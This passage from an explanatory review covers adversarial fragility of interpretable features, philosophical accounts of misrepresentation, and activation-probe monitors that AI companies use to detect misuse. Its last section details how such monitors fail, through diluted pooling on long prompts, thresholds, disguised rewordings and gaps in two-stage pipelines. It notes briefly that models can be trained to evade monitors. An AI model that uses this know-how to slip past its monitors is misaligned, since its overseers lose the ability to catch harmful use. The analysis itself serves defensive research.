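The 67.3% figure probably understates how often such networks generally agree with people, because the researchers selected pictures on which robust networks disagree. The experiment included no standard networks, so it cannot show whether adversarial training brought the classifiers closer to people. Reznik and colleagues cite earlier work on handwritten digits and small photographs in which people tended to agree with adversarially trained networks over standard ones. The new result shows a large remaining gap between robust networks and people. This fits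 the training formula, which keeps a network's answers stable near the training images but does not constrain them elsewhere.

### What happens to single units

Studies of whole networks do not show whether a particular unit becomes easier to describe. Chen and colleagues examined individual units with Network Dissection. This method compares the regions of pictures where a unit is active with the regions that people have marked for about 1,400 concepts. Each concept's score is the area where the two regions overlap divided by the total area they cover, and the unit is labelled with the highest-scoring concept.

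Adversarial training shifted these labels from objects towards simpler concepts. In GoogLeNet, the number of units labelled with a colour rose by 102% and with a texture by 34%, while object labels fell by 20% and object-part labels by 26%. The adversarially trained AlexNet had 30 fewer units for dogs than the standard one and 40 more for sky. Each of its units also responded to slightly fewer concepts, 22.4 on average instead of 26.1.

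Adversarial training often replaces a standard network's dog-head units with units that respond to colours, stripes or other simple patterns. These units may be easier to describe accurately, but they reveal less about how the network recognises a dog.

The labels can also mislead. When Chen and colleagues tested the networks on pictures that combined the outline of one object with the texture of another, the adversarially trained networks classified them by outline about 67% of the time, compared with 25% for standard networks. Yet the adversarially trained networks had more units labelled as texture detectors than the standard ones. Setting such a unit to zero in the adversarially trained AlexNet disrupted recognition by shape about as much as recognition by texture, so "texture" was at best a partial description of what the unit contributed.

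Other evidence suggests that the surviving descriptions become more dependable. Dong and colleagues trained a VGG-16 with their own version of adversarial training and measured how consistently its units responded to particular concepts. The training hardly changed consistency over all images, but raised it on attacked ones. In the standard network, far fewer units matched their concepts once the researchers attacked the images.

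### Simpler representations, but not always smaller circuits

Researchers can ask whether adversarial training also simplifies the computation that connects features in language models. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, continued training GPT-2 Small on a billion tokens, once normally and once with worst-case perturbations to the numbers that represent each token. Both versions still completed sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name more than 99% of the time.

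The adversarially trained model looked simpler when analysed with an SAE. Reconstruction error was 2.65% lower than for the normally trained model, and 1,196 latents were active at the relevant words, compared with 1,612. A researcher would have less to inspect if those latents were all that mattered.

Elimadi then looked for the circuit behind the behaviour, meaning the smallest set of connections that restores it. The test keeps the chosen connections as they are and gives all the others the values they would have if the two names were swapped. The table shows how many of the model's 32,491 connections were needed to restore a given share of its preference for the right name.

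| Share restored | Normal training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

The adversarially trained model was no easier to explain when a rough account of the behaviour was enough, but for a nearly complete account its circuit was an eighth of the size. Elimadi tested only a few circuit sizes, so the ties at 80% and 85% may hide smaller differences. The advantage at 90% and 95% appeared in every adversarially trained version and with a second collection of text.

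This is good evidence that adversarial training can make a complete explanation shorter, at least for one behaviour in a small model. Elimadi counted latents and connections but did not test whether people could describe them, so the result does not show that the explanation is easier to understand. The training also lowered the model's score from 0.671 to 0.442 on another task, which requires it to name a later year than the one in the prompt.

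### Interpretable or not, fragile or not

Features occur in all four combinations of interpretable and fragile, though researchers have measured some far better than others.

| | Fragile | Less fragile |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable | Unit 147 of VGG-16 follows bird heads in ordinary photographs, but faint noise activates it without a bird (Dong and colleagues) | The "deer" score of a network with 71.07% accuracy under attack; images grown from noise to raise it look like deer (Salvatore and colleagues) |
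| Not interpretable | The "cat" score of a network with 0% accuracy under attack; images grown to raise it look like noise (Salvatore and colleagues) | The "frog" score of a network with 43.21% accuracy under attack; images grown to raise it are unrecognisable (Salvatore and colleagues) |

Which row a feature belongs in depends on the test images. Both examples in the bottom row are there because their descriptions fail on images generated from noise. The standard network is 94.78% accurate on ordinary photographs, so "cat" describes its cat score well on those images and the score would belong in the top row. Unit 147 would move from the top row to the bottom if the test used Dong and colleagues' altered photographs.

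Interpretable but fragile features are the best-documented kind. Besides unit 147, they include the curve detectors of InceptionV1 and the snow and mountain units that Bau and colleagues disturbed with an attack. A biological example is the monkey recording site that preferred pressure gauges until the researchers altered pictures of dogs.

There is also good evidence that some features are both interpretable and fairly robust, but it mostly concerns class scores. The evidence for units inside a network consists largely of averages over many units, such as Dong and colleagues' consistency measure.

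The evidence is weakest for robust features that people cannot interpret. A network with 43.21% accuracy under attack still misclassifies more than half of the attacked pictures, and that accuracy covers all ten classes, not just the frog score.

Features that are neither interpretable nor robust may be very common, but they are hard to document. If nobody can say what a unit detects, researchers can measure how sensitive it is, but they can't check whether it still detects the same thing.

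## Whether fragility makes a feature's description false

Unit 147 responds to bird heads in photographs, and also to faint noise on pictures that contain no bird. Whether this makes "bird-head detector" a false description depends on what people mean by the phrase, which they often don't specify.

### Three claims in one description

"This unit detects dogs" can mean at least three things. The tracking claim is that, on ordinary inputs, the unit's response is a good indicator of whether a dog is present. The use claim is that the network relies on the response as a sign of dogs when it computes its answer. The exact claim is that, on every input, the unit responds if and only if a dog is present.

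If we read a feature's description as an exact claim, a single altered picture refutes it, but so do ordinary mistakes. The airplane unit that Bau and colleagues studied misclassified many unaltered photographs. Reading descriptions this way would mean rejecting nearly all of them, even without perturbations.

Whether the tracking claim holds depends on the mix of inputs. Suppose a unit responds correctly to 95% of ordinary photographs and incorrectly to every attacked one. Its overall accuracy is 94.99% if attackers alter one picture in 10,000, but 47.5% if they alter half. Worst-case perturbations therefore refute the tracking claim only where people expect to encounter them. Fragility under everyday variation is stronger evidence against the claim. Many of the rare SAE latents that Huang and colleagues tested switched off after a paraphrase. Where the paraphrase preserved what the latent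 supposedly detects, the description was wrong about an ordinary input.

Fragility can support the use claim. If noise activates a bird-head unit and the network calls a car a bird as a result, the network is evidently using the unit's response as a sign of birds. The network mistook most of the altered pictures that activated unit 147 for birds. This doesn't prove that unit 147 contributed to the mistakes, because the noise changed many other units too. A researcher could check by resetting only unit 147 to its value on the unaltered picture. If the score for birds falls, the unit contributed to the mistake.

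Later layers receive the unit's value but no information about what caused it, so when the unit responds falsely, the network gets the right answer only when other units outweigh it. The evidence against the claim that the network uses the unit would instead be that forcing its response up and down changes nothing the network computes about birds, which can happen even with a perfectly robust feature.

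### Why a better description might include the fragile pattern

The monkey recordings suggest that almost any image has small perturbations that are effective. If the same is true for a dog-head unit, its description fails on images nearly identical to the photographs on which it passed its tests, as well as on strange inputs very different from them.

If the response disappears while the dog is still in the picture, the response must depend on something besides the dog. A description that also names this other thing will predict everything that "dog" predicted, plus the cases where "dog" fails. In the simple case of the mixed brightness detector, adding the checkerboard to the description makes it hold for every image. It is hard to see why anyone who knew both descriptions would prefer the shorter, less accurate one.

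This is a good argument about what makes a feature respond, but it goes wrong if it becomes a rule that a feature stands for everything that makes it respond. Under that rule, the feature could never be mistaken. Philosophers of mind know the same problem from what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* calls the crude causal theory, on which a mental representation represents whatever causes it. If you glimpse crumpled paper blowing down a street and see it as a cat, the paper caused your CAT representation. On the crude theory, the representation therefore covers crumpled paper as well as cats, and you made no mistake. The philosopher Jerry Fodor named this the disjunction problem, because the representation ends up meaning "cat or crumpled paper" when it should mean "cat".

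"Bird head, or noise of a certain kind" has the same form. That is no objection if we only want to predict unit 147's response, but it matters where the error occurred if we want to explain why the network called a car a bird. The two descriptions place the error differently, although they agree about every number in the network. If the unit's description is "bird head", the unit responded incorrectly to the car and later layers passed the error on. If it is "bird head or noise", the unit responded correctly, and the error occurred when later layers processed its response as evidence of a bird.

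### Frogs, pellets and functions

A frog's visual system responds to small, dark, moving things, and the frog snaps at them. It catches flies this way, but it will also snap at a pellet. Teleological theories of content tie what a representation means to its function, usually what natural selection or learning favoured it for, so some responses can count as mistakes. Hearts can have the function of pumping blood even though some fail, and a detector can similarly have the function of detecting something that is absent at a given moment.

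Fred Dretske proposed that a representation means what it has the function of indicating. His best-known example is a bacterium whose tiny internal magnets lead it down into sediment with little oxygen, where it can survive. A bar magnet held nearby can lead it upwards to its death. This resembles an adversarial perturbation, since the experimenter supplies the magnetic cue without the low oxygen that normally comes with it. If the magnets have the function of indicating low oxygen, this is a case of misrepresentation, but Dretske saw that one could equally say they have the function of indicating magnetic north, in which case there was no mistake.

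Ruth Millikan bases a representation's content on the system that uses it. The content is the condition that had to hold for that system to do its job in the normal way, on the occasions that explain why the system exists. A frog's prey-catching system feeds the frog only when there is food where it snaps, so the representation means "frog food", and the frog misrepresents the pellet. Karen Neander bases the content on what the visual system evolved to respond to. A frog's eyes and brain can't react to nutritional value, so selection can't have favoured them for doing so. The content is "something small, dark and moving", and the frog represents the pellet correctly.

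For a network, training would take the place of natural selection. In a network that names scenes, Bau and colleagues found a unit that responds to airplanes. The network's later layers do their job when they name the scene correctly, so on a theory like Millikan's the unit's content might be "airfield". On Neander's, it would more likely be "airplane", or the shapes that airplanes have. The two theories would then differ on whether the unit is correct when it responds to an ordinary, unperturbed photograph of an airplane in a museum.

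Neander's and Millikan's theories can also differ on a fragile dog-head unit. If the unit's faint residue contributes nothing useful, as in Goh's contaminated features, it is like the sound of a heart, which accompanies pumping but did not help anyone's ancestors survive. Training did not favour the unit for responding to the residue, so on either theory a response caused by it is a mistake. If the residue picks up faint evidence for dogs, as in Goh's ensembles, training did favour it. Neander's theory could then count the faint pattern as part of what the unit represents, which would make a response to that pattern correct. On Millikan's theory, the response is still a mistake if no dog is there, because later layers need a dog to get the answer right. Researchers could find out which kind of residue a unit has by removing the residue from the weights and measuring whether accuracy on ordinary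 photographs falls.

Fodor objected that functions are often too vague to determine content. If the small, dark, moving things near a frog were all flies, and all the flies were small, dark and moving, detecting either would have served the frog equally well. The usual reply is that selection favours a trait for the property that actually made the difference. This helps when a detector is sensitive to only one of the two properties. A fragile feature is sensitive to both the dog and the faint pattern, so the reply is less decisive here than it is for hearts.

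Philosophers also disagree about whether the frog problem has a solution, so interpretability researchers can't simply adopt an answer from that debate. The 2022 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry says the leading theories have ample resources to deal with the problem, while *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* describes a consensus that none of the many proposals is convincing.

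Functions also depend on history. A standard objection uses the case of Swampman, an exact replica of a person that forms by accident. On these theories, Swampman has no thoughts about anything because he has no history of selection or learning. Likewise, if a random process happened to produce the weights of a trained classifier, no experiment on the two networks could distinguish them, but only the trained one would have features that mean "dog".

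### Misrepresentation as a test

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria for representation. A layer's activity represents a property if it carries information about the property, if the system uses that information for its task, and if the activity can misrepresent the property on some input. Activity can meet these criteria to different degrees. On this account, a false response doesn't show that a feature fails to represent dogs, because a feature must be capable of being wrong about dogs to represent them.

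Harding turns each criterion into an experiment using probes. Let h be the layer's activity, g(h) the probabilities that a probe assigns to the possible values of the property, and p the true ones. The information criterion is met if some probe predicts the property well on new inputs. To test use, a researcher changes the activity so that the probe becomes less certain, and checks whether the system's output gets worse. To test misrepresentation, the researcher applies a change a that moves the probe closer to the truth,

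D(p ‖ g(a(h))) < D(p ‖ g(h)),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Probes for other properties should give nearly the same answers as before. If the system's output improves, the original activity misrepresented the property.

In one of Harding's examples, the language model BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, possibly because it represented "waltzes" as a verb. If so, changing BERT's activations until the probes classify the word as a noun should raise the probability BERT gives to "grammatical".

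The same test would work on an altered photograph of a car that activates a dog-head unit. Suppose a probe gives a 90% probability that the picture contains a dog. The divergence from the truth is −log₂(0.1), or about 3.3 bits. A correction that lowers the probability to 20% reduces the divergence to about 0.3 bits. If the network now classifies the picture as a car, the false dog signal was part of the reason for its mistake. If the classification doesn't change, either the dog signal didn't matter or other false signals were enough to cause the mistake.

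Replacing the whole layer's activity with its activity on the unaltered photograph would not be a fair test, because it would restore the right answer whatever the dog-head unit did. Harding raises the related problem that swapping activity between inputs assumes the second input is represented correctly. That assumption can't be taken for granted, because failures of robustness are among the main reasons for wanting to explain these models.

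Superposition makes corrections harder to interpret. In the earlier example of three features in two dimensions, the readouts of features 1 and 2 are both 0.5 when those two features are active. Removing the activity along feature 1's direction lowers its readout to zero but raises feature 2's to 0.75. An improvement in the output could come from either change. Harding points out that this kind of removal always has such side effects when there are more properties than dimensions, and suggests comparing them with the effects of random changes of the same size.

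*Representation in large language models* (2025) drops the misrepresentation criterion, arguing that representation and misrepresentation alone explain nothing, so a test for representation need not require the possibility of misrepresentation. It also objects to tying representation to a particular task, because this makes claims about it less general. Without the criterion, false responses would no longer have to be possible, but they still wouldn't be evidence against a description. The correction experiment would still show whether a false response contributed to a wrong answer, which is more useful to know about a fragile feature.

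### Descriptions that hold over a range

We can say where a fragile description holds instead of rejecting it or excusing its failures as mistakes. Woodward's account of explanation in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences* (2000) fits this option. He developed it to show how sciences whose generalisations have exceptions can still explain things.

On Woodward's account, a generalisation can explain if it is invariant, meaning that it continues to hold under at least some interventions on the things it relates. To test whether X affects Y, an intervention changes X in a way that can affect Y only through X. Heating a gas in a rigid container raises its pressure by the amount the ideal gas law predicts, so the law helps explain the pressure. A falling barometer reliably predicts a storm, but nailing its needle to a low reading does not cause one, so the barometer does not explain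 the storm.

For a dog-head unit, the matching intervention is to add a dog's head to a picture, or remove one, without changing anything else. If the unit's response changes accordingly, the description passes. If the unit really responds to the grass that dogs often stand on, adding a dog to a picture of a kitchen will hardly affect it, and "dog head" fails as the barometer does. The curve detectors of InceptionV1 are fragile, but they do well on this test, since they responded as described to artificial curves that the researchers drew.

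An adversarial perturbation changes something other than the dog, which Woodward would call a background condition. He does not require a generalisation to hold under every change in the background, or even under every intervention on its own variables. Fragility therefore narrows the range of conditions under which "dog head" explains the response, but does not eliminate it. Hitchcock and Woodward count an explanation as deeper when this range is wider, so if two dog-head units behave alike on photographs, the more robust one would support the deeper explanation.

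The philosopher Nicholas Shea makes robustness a condition of representation, but his standard is also limited. He requires a system to produce the same outcome in response to different inputs and in different circumstances. A plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes fails, while one that also reacts to light barely passes. A network that names dogs correctly across breeds, poses and lighting easily passes, however fragile its units are.

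The comparison with gases is imperfect because the ideal gas law breaks down at high pressures, which a gauge can measure, while an image on which a fragile feature's description holds can look exactly like one on which it fails. The range over which the description holds therefore has to be defined by something other than appearance, such as where the image came from. A researcher who took the photographs can use the description "responds to dog heads in photographs straight from the camera", but it is less useful to someone who received them from a stranger.

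The range can also refer to perturbation size. For example, the mixed brightness detector's response stays within half a standard deviation of its original value for every perturbation of L2 size up to about 0.3. For a deep network, such a range is provisional because a search can miss the worst perturbation.

Blanchard, Vasilyeva and Lombrozo (2018) argue in *Stability, Breadth and Guidance* that philosophers have lumped two separate virtues together as stability. A feature's description can similarly have two separate virtues: it can hold on many inputs, and it can specify which inputs those are. Adversarial training may help a description hold on many inputs. Specifying those inputs takes only a few extra words, which most feature labels lack.

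### Real patterns, artefacts and errors

Whether a description should mention the fragile pattern also depends on what the pattern is. The debate over Ilyas and colleagues' relabelling experiments has mostly been about whether such patterns are noise or real properties of the data. *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning* (Buckner, 2020) adds the possibility that they are artefacts, systematic patterns produced by the interaction between an instrument and the world.

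The same artefact can be useful evidence or an error, depending on the purpose. When a sum of smooth waves approximates a sudden step, it overshoots beside the step by about 9% of the step's height. Adding more waves makes the overshoot narrower but never removes it. The overshoot shows where the step is, but gives the wrong value for the signal there. In Buckner's example of a heartbeat recording, the overshoot may help someone time the beats, but could mislead someone who needs the voltage to set a pacemaker.

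This limits what we can conclude from the relabelling experiments, because an artefact of how networks process photographs could also help predict the labels of unaltered photographs.

A pattern can be real even if people can't see it. Some animals have four kinds of colour receptor and see contrasts in a bird's plumage that most people can't. A description of what attracts the bird's mate would be incomplete without those contrasts. If a dog-head unit responds to an equally real property of dogs that people can't see, the description "dog head" is incomplete in the same way.

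Buckner relates the choice between such descriptions to a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Something is "grue" if it is green before a certain date or blue after it. Every emerald examined before that date fits "green" and "grue" equally well, and Goodman thought only habit justified preferring "green". W. V. Quine answered that evolution had shaped people to notice properties worth tracking. Networks lack that history, so a property that looks contrived to people might still be a good one for a network to use. But choosing between "dog head" and "dog head, or a certain faint pattern" is easier than Goodman's puzzle, because researchers can add the faint pattern to a picture today, while nobody can see in advance what color emeralds will be after the date.

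Buckner recommends identifying artefacts by finding out which network designs and training choices produce which patterns, and by checking whether different methods find the same patterns. Crawford and colleagues' comparison of a network with four retrained copies is a limited version of the second check. Copies with the same design could share an artefact, so networks of different designs would be a better test.

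Artefacts can also spoil the interventions that Woodward's account requires. Early image generators left checkerboard patterns in their pictures. If a researcher used such a generator to add a dog's head to an image, the checkerboard alone might change a fragile unit's response, so the edit would affect the response through something other than the dog's head.

### One monkey site and one SAE latent

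Two examples from earlier experiments show what these positions imply. In one, the recording site in a monkey's IT cortex responded most strongly to pressure gauges until Guo and colleagues altered pictures of dogs. In the other, Li and colleagues switched off the latent associated with verbs such as "hurled" by changing "several" to "Mesozoic" earlier in the sentence.

| Position | Site that prefers gauges | Latent for verbs such as "hurled" |
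|---|---|---|
| Exact claim | False, because altered dogs drive it | False, because the verb is there and the latent is off |
| Crude causal theory | It stands for gauges and altered dogs alike | It stands for whatever switches it on, so it cannot be wrong |
| Function (Millikan, Neander) | "Gauge" is probably wrong even without perturbations | It may stand for the model's activity, not for verbs |
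| Misrepresentation (Harding) | True if the brain uses the signal and correcting it would improve the monkey's judgement | True if the model uses the signal and correcting it would improve the model's output |
| Range (Woodward) | Holds for unaltered pictures if adding a gauge raises the response | Holds for ordinary wording if changing the verb changes the response |

The exact claim and the range view agree about how the feature responds to every input and differ only over how much the word "detects" implies, so no experiment can decide between them. Stating the range is better practice, because readers learn about the failures and keep a description that predicts most responses.

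Evolution can't have favoured monkeys for detecting pressure gauges. Under a function theory, the site would instead detect some property that existed before gauges and that gauges share, perhaps a round outline. If the altered dogs contain a faint trace of that property, the site may be responding correctly to it, and the mistake would be in the description, which was taken from a list of photograph categories. Recording the site's responses to simple shapes, at full strength and then very faint, would help to test this.

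To find out whether the brain treats the response as a sign of gauges, researchers could train a monkey to choose between "gauge" and "dog", then record from the site while the monkey judges altered images of dogs. In their reply to Guo and colleagues, Lonnqvist and colleagues predict that the monkey will still choose "dog". That would show that the response does not decide the judgement alone, though it might contribute. Electrically stimulating the site would be more informative. If stimulation made the monkey choose "gauge" more often, later brain areas would be using activity there as evidence for gauges.

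The latent poses a different problem because normally only the SAE's decoder uses it, not the language model. By Millikan's reasoning, the latent would then stand for a component of the language model's activity, and people would have added the link to verbs. If "Mesozoic" removed that component, the latent correctly switched off. But if people use the latent to find such verbs, it arguably gains that purpose too, and by that standard it failed when it did not activate at "hurled".

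An experiment on the model could separate these cases. Researchers would first compare the model's predictions in the two versions of the sentence for words that depend on the verb, such as what the man hurled and where it landed. If those predictions are the same, the model still has the information about the verb, and the latent failed to detect it. If they get worse, researchers would add the missing component back into the model's activity at "hurled". An improvement would show that the model had lost some information about the verb and that this direction carries some of that information. If nothing improved, the model probably does not rely on this direction for such verbs, and the description would be wrong as a claim about how the model uses the direction, even though it predicts the latent's response to ordinary text.

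## What fragility means for monitors built on features

Some AI companies use a language model's internal activity to detect misuse while the model runs. These companies accept text from anyone, so they can't rely on a feature description that holds only for ordinary inputs. A missed warning may let a harmful request through.

### From internal activity to a flag

Most of these monitors use a probe trained on labelled examples, not a single ready-made feature. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe probes that Google DeepMind developed to detect when users ask Gemini for help with cyberattacks. The simplest one reads the activity h_j of a middle layer at each token j of the prompt. It gives each token a score w·h_j, where w is a list of learned weights, then pools the scores by averaging them over all n tokens. The monitor raises a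 flag if the average exceeds a threshold τ:

(1/n)·Σ w·h_j > τ.

An SAE latent can take the place of the probe's score, and the other steps stay the same.

Probes need little extra computation because they read activity the model has already computed. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, found that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% the size of the guarded model, with virtually no extra computation.

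Every step can introduce fragility. Rewording a prompt can change the activity even when the meaning stays the same. A probe with much of its weight on directions in which the training texts hardly vary will then be fragile for the same reason as the checkerboard detector. An SAE latent near its cutoff may also switch off.

Pooling adds a weakness that depends on prompt length. Suppose a harmful passage of 50 tokens scores 4 per token and all other tokens score −2. In a prompt of 100 tokens, the average is 1, and a monitor with a threshold of 0 flags it. In a prompt of 10,000 tokens, the average is −1.97, and the monitor misses the same passage.

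Taking the highest score instead of the average would catch the passage in both prompts, but a single ordinary token could cause a false alarm. If one ordinary token in a million scores above the threshold, and these errors are independent, a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens has a 59% chance of being flagged.

The monitor's threshold turns a continuous score into a yes or no, so a tiny change in the score can hide a case that was only just above it. The consequences depend on how the company runs the monitor. *Undercurrent* (2026), a system for running probes on live models, distinguishes inline probes, which can stop the model's reply, from asynchronous ones, which only observe. Operators also choose whether the reply continues ("fails open") or stops ("fails closed") when an inline probe doesn't return a result in time.

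### Inputs written to avoid a flag

In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) distinguish cooperative settings, where everyone wants the same thing, from adversarial ones, where interests conflict. A company that builds a skin cancer detection tool wants doctors to understand its output, but a bank that has refused someone a loan has a reason to give an explanation that the applicant can't easily contest. Many different explanations can fit a single decision by a complex model, so the bank can pick one that suits it, and nobody is likely to notice.

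Li and colleagues applied these terms to SAEs and concluded that SAE latents might be ill-suited to monitoring without further processing. Unlike the bank, the company running a monitor usually wants it to work, and the person with a reason to mislead is the user, who chooses the input. This makes the problem easier in one way, because the company can keep testing and repairing the monitor, whereas the bank has little reason to improve its explanations.

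A monitor's recall is the share of harmful cases it flags, and researchers always measure it on a particular set of cases. Recall on ordinary cases doesn't measure how well the monitor catches cases that someone has altered to lower its score. Two monitors could flag the same 95 of 100 ordinary cases and differ completely on altered ones, just as two features can agree on every photograph even if only one is fragile. Researchers have found that people can evade monitors with optimised inputs, and that training can produce models that evade them.

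If q is the share of harmful cases that people have altered, overall recall is

(1 − q)·R_ordinary + q·R_altered.

Suppose a monitor flags 95% of ordinary cases and 10% of altered ones, and a fifth of the cases are altered. Overall recall is then 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 10% = 78%.

Improving the monitor on ordinary cases would hardly help. Raising ordinary recall from 95% to 99% brings the total from 78% to about 81%, while raising recall on altered cases from 10% to 50% brings it to 86%. These totals may overstate the harm prevented, because people who disguise their requests may also be the ones most able to do damage. The share q of altered cases can also grow once people learn that a monitor exists.

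### Changes of topic and language

Monitors also receive inputs that differ from their training data even when no one is trying to evade them. SAE latents might handle such inputs well, since a latent for a general concept should still work when the surrounding text changes. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline had appeared on a front page. They compared ordinary probes on the activations of Gemma 2 9B with probes on the SAE latents that differed most between the two answers.

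For eight of the tasks, the group also altered the test texts. They changed the language of some texts. In others, they changed how names were written or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters. They also used harder versions of two standard language tests. Ordinary logistic regression generally held up better than the SAE probes.

Part of the problem was that some SAE probes included irrelevant latents. A probe for the phrase "living room" included a latent that responded to materials for scientific experiments. When the researchers kept only the most relevant of its eight latents, the probe's AUC on the altered texts rose by 0.024. The same change raised AUC by 0.052 on another task. AUC is the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one.

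Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind, also got a negative result when they tested whether SAEs help to detect harmful intent in unfamiliar kinds of prompts. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025), however, compared SAE-based and ordinary probes at detecting whether a question was answerable. Ordinary probes did better on the kind of data they were trained on, but results on four other datasets were mixed, and ordinary probes varied a lot too. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) found that SAE-based probes beat ordinary ones, and recommended them when little computing power is available.

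An SAE latent with a clear description is not reliably a steadier detector than an unnamed direction. The same may be true of single units. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose units in language models partly by their descriptions and used them to detect harmful text. The units generally did better than keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

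Ordinary probes can transfer well when the change is limited. *Legible Failures* (2026) used probes to detect when a model had mixed up which facts belonged to which person or thing in its prompt. Without retraining, the probes detected these errors better than the models' own confidence did in all six models tested when any one of the vocabulary, the distracting text or the amount of interfering material changed. When two of these changed at once, the probes still did better in five of the models.

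### Changes of length and source

A probe that works on short prompts can fail on long ones. Kramár and colleagues used short prompts to train most of their probes and to set the thresholds, then tested the probes on very long prompts. The long prompts were mostly program code, and the harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens. An attention probe, listed in the table, learns how much weight to give each token when it pools the scores.

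| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe, highest-scoring window of ten tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
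| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify the text | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The averaging probe missed nearly every long attack, as we would expect if the harmless code diluted the harmful request. Taking the highest moving average fixed this but caused many false alarms. These failures come mostly from the pooling, since the same linear probe missed or caught the long attacks depending on how the researchers combined its scores.

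Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, built a more elaborate probe for Beam, a large model from Reflection AI. It reads one layer and updates a small memory at each token, so each score can reflect earlier parts of the conversation. They trained it on about a million labelled passages, each containing a single request, action or explanation. They set its thresholds to flag 5% of harmless conversations in a validation set, then kept those thresholds fixed.

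| Source of test conversations | Harmful conversations detected | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Automated attacks on models | 97.8% | 2.5% |
| Real deployment | 92.5% | 6.9% |
| Gray Swan, a security company | 89.8% | 19.3% |
| Handshake, a data supplier | 98.1% | 9.6% |

The false-alarm rate for Gray Swan's conversations has a standard error of almost 9 percentage points. But the rates vary widely across the four sources, even though the training data included all of them. A single threshold therefore has different error rates for different groups of users, and a company that tested only on its own automated attacks would overestimate the monitor's performance.

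The probe did worse on isolated requests, which differ from the long conversations in its training data. It flagged 78.7% of harmful requests in an outside collection, compared with 94.7% in the main test. But it flagged only 0.56% of 3,217 harmless programming sessions, far below the 5% rate the group had set it for.

The group mainly compared the probe with Kimi K3, a large language model prompted to judge the text. The probe detected 93.1% of harmful passages and Kimi K3 detected 72.7%, but the probe also flagged more of the harmless passages (10.8% compared with 7.2%). The two were much closer at detecting harmful conversations as a whole, at 94.1% and 92.6%. The probe also had the advantage of being trained on labels from the same automated procedure that labelled the test passages. The result is good evidence that a probe can match a much more expensive text monitor on familiar kinds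 of conversation, but weaker evidence that it is better at recognizing misuse in general.

### What reduces fragility, and what it costs

Training on more varied examples helps a monitor handle the kinds of change those examples contain. When Kramár and colleagues added long prompts to the attention probe's training data, the share of long attacks it missed fell from 87.9% to 1.3%. Training cost 22 times as much, because the activity for long prompts did not fit in the processors' memory. The benefit carried over only partly to other changes. The probe still missed 35.5% of short attacks that a language model had reworded to disguise them, down from 43.4%.

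Training on worst-case perturbations might generalize further, but in image classifiers it lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. The search during training may also miss perturbations that people later find. Alfano and colleagues' probe was still improving at a million labelled passages, which suggests that more data would help. But the probe did worse on real conversations, and collecting data from real use is harder than generating it.

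Better pooling takes less compute than training on long prompts. The attention probe that was trained only on short prompts, but used the highest-scoring window of ten tokens, did nearly as well on long prompts as the probe trained on them. Averaging over a window also reduces the effect of stray tokens.

As with neurons, though, averaging doesn't protect against a perturbation that moves every score in the same direction. It can also dilute the scores from a harmful passage shorter than the window. In the Gemini tests, no pooling method was best at everything. The window probe had low error rates on long prompts, but it missed 42.5% of the disguised attacks, about as many as the ordinary attention probe.

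Combining a probe with a separate text classifier can help because the two may make different mistakes. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Anthropic built to stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a second stage, which combines a probe's score with a text classifier's. The group found that the probe and the classifier seemed to pick up complementary signals.

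In a trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of exchanges, while an earlier system that used only text classifiers had refused 0.38%. The new system needed less than a fortieth of the computing power of running a text classifier on every exchange. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking it, and no single attack got answers to all eight test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model gave.

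How the two detectors are combined matters a great deal. Suppose a probe forwards only 10% of altered attacks to the text classifier, which detects 90% of the attacks it receives. Together they catch 9%. If both check all traffic and either can raise a flag, they catch 91%, provided they miss attacks independently. But the company then has to pay to run the text classifier on all traffic, which the probe was supposed to avoid.

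A company can reduce this problem by making the first stage easy to trigger. In an earlier version of Anthropic's system, which used a small language model as the first stage, Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold low enough to pass on the vast majority of attacks that testers had collected. About 10% of all traffic then went to the second stage. Kramár and colleagues instead used two thresholds. They cleared prompts that the probe scored very low, flagged those it scored very high, and sent the rest to a language model. Combined with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the probe had a lower overall error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the uncertainty was large. An attack that scores below the lower threshold still never reaches the language model.

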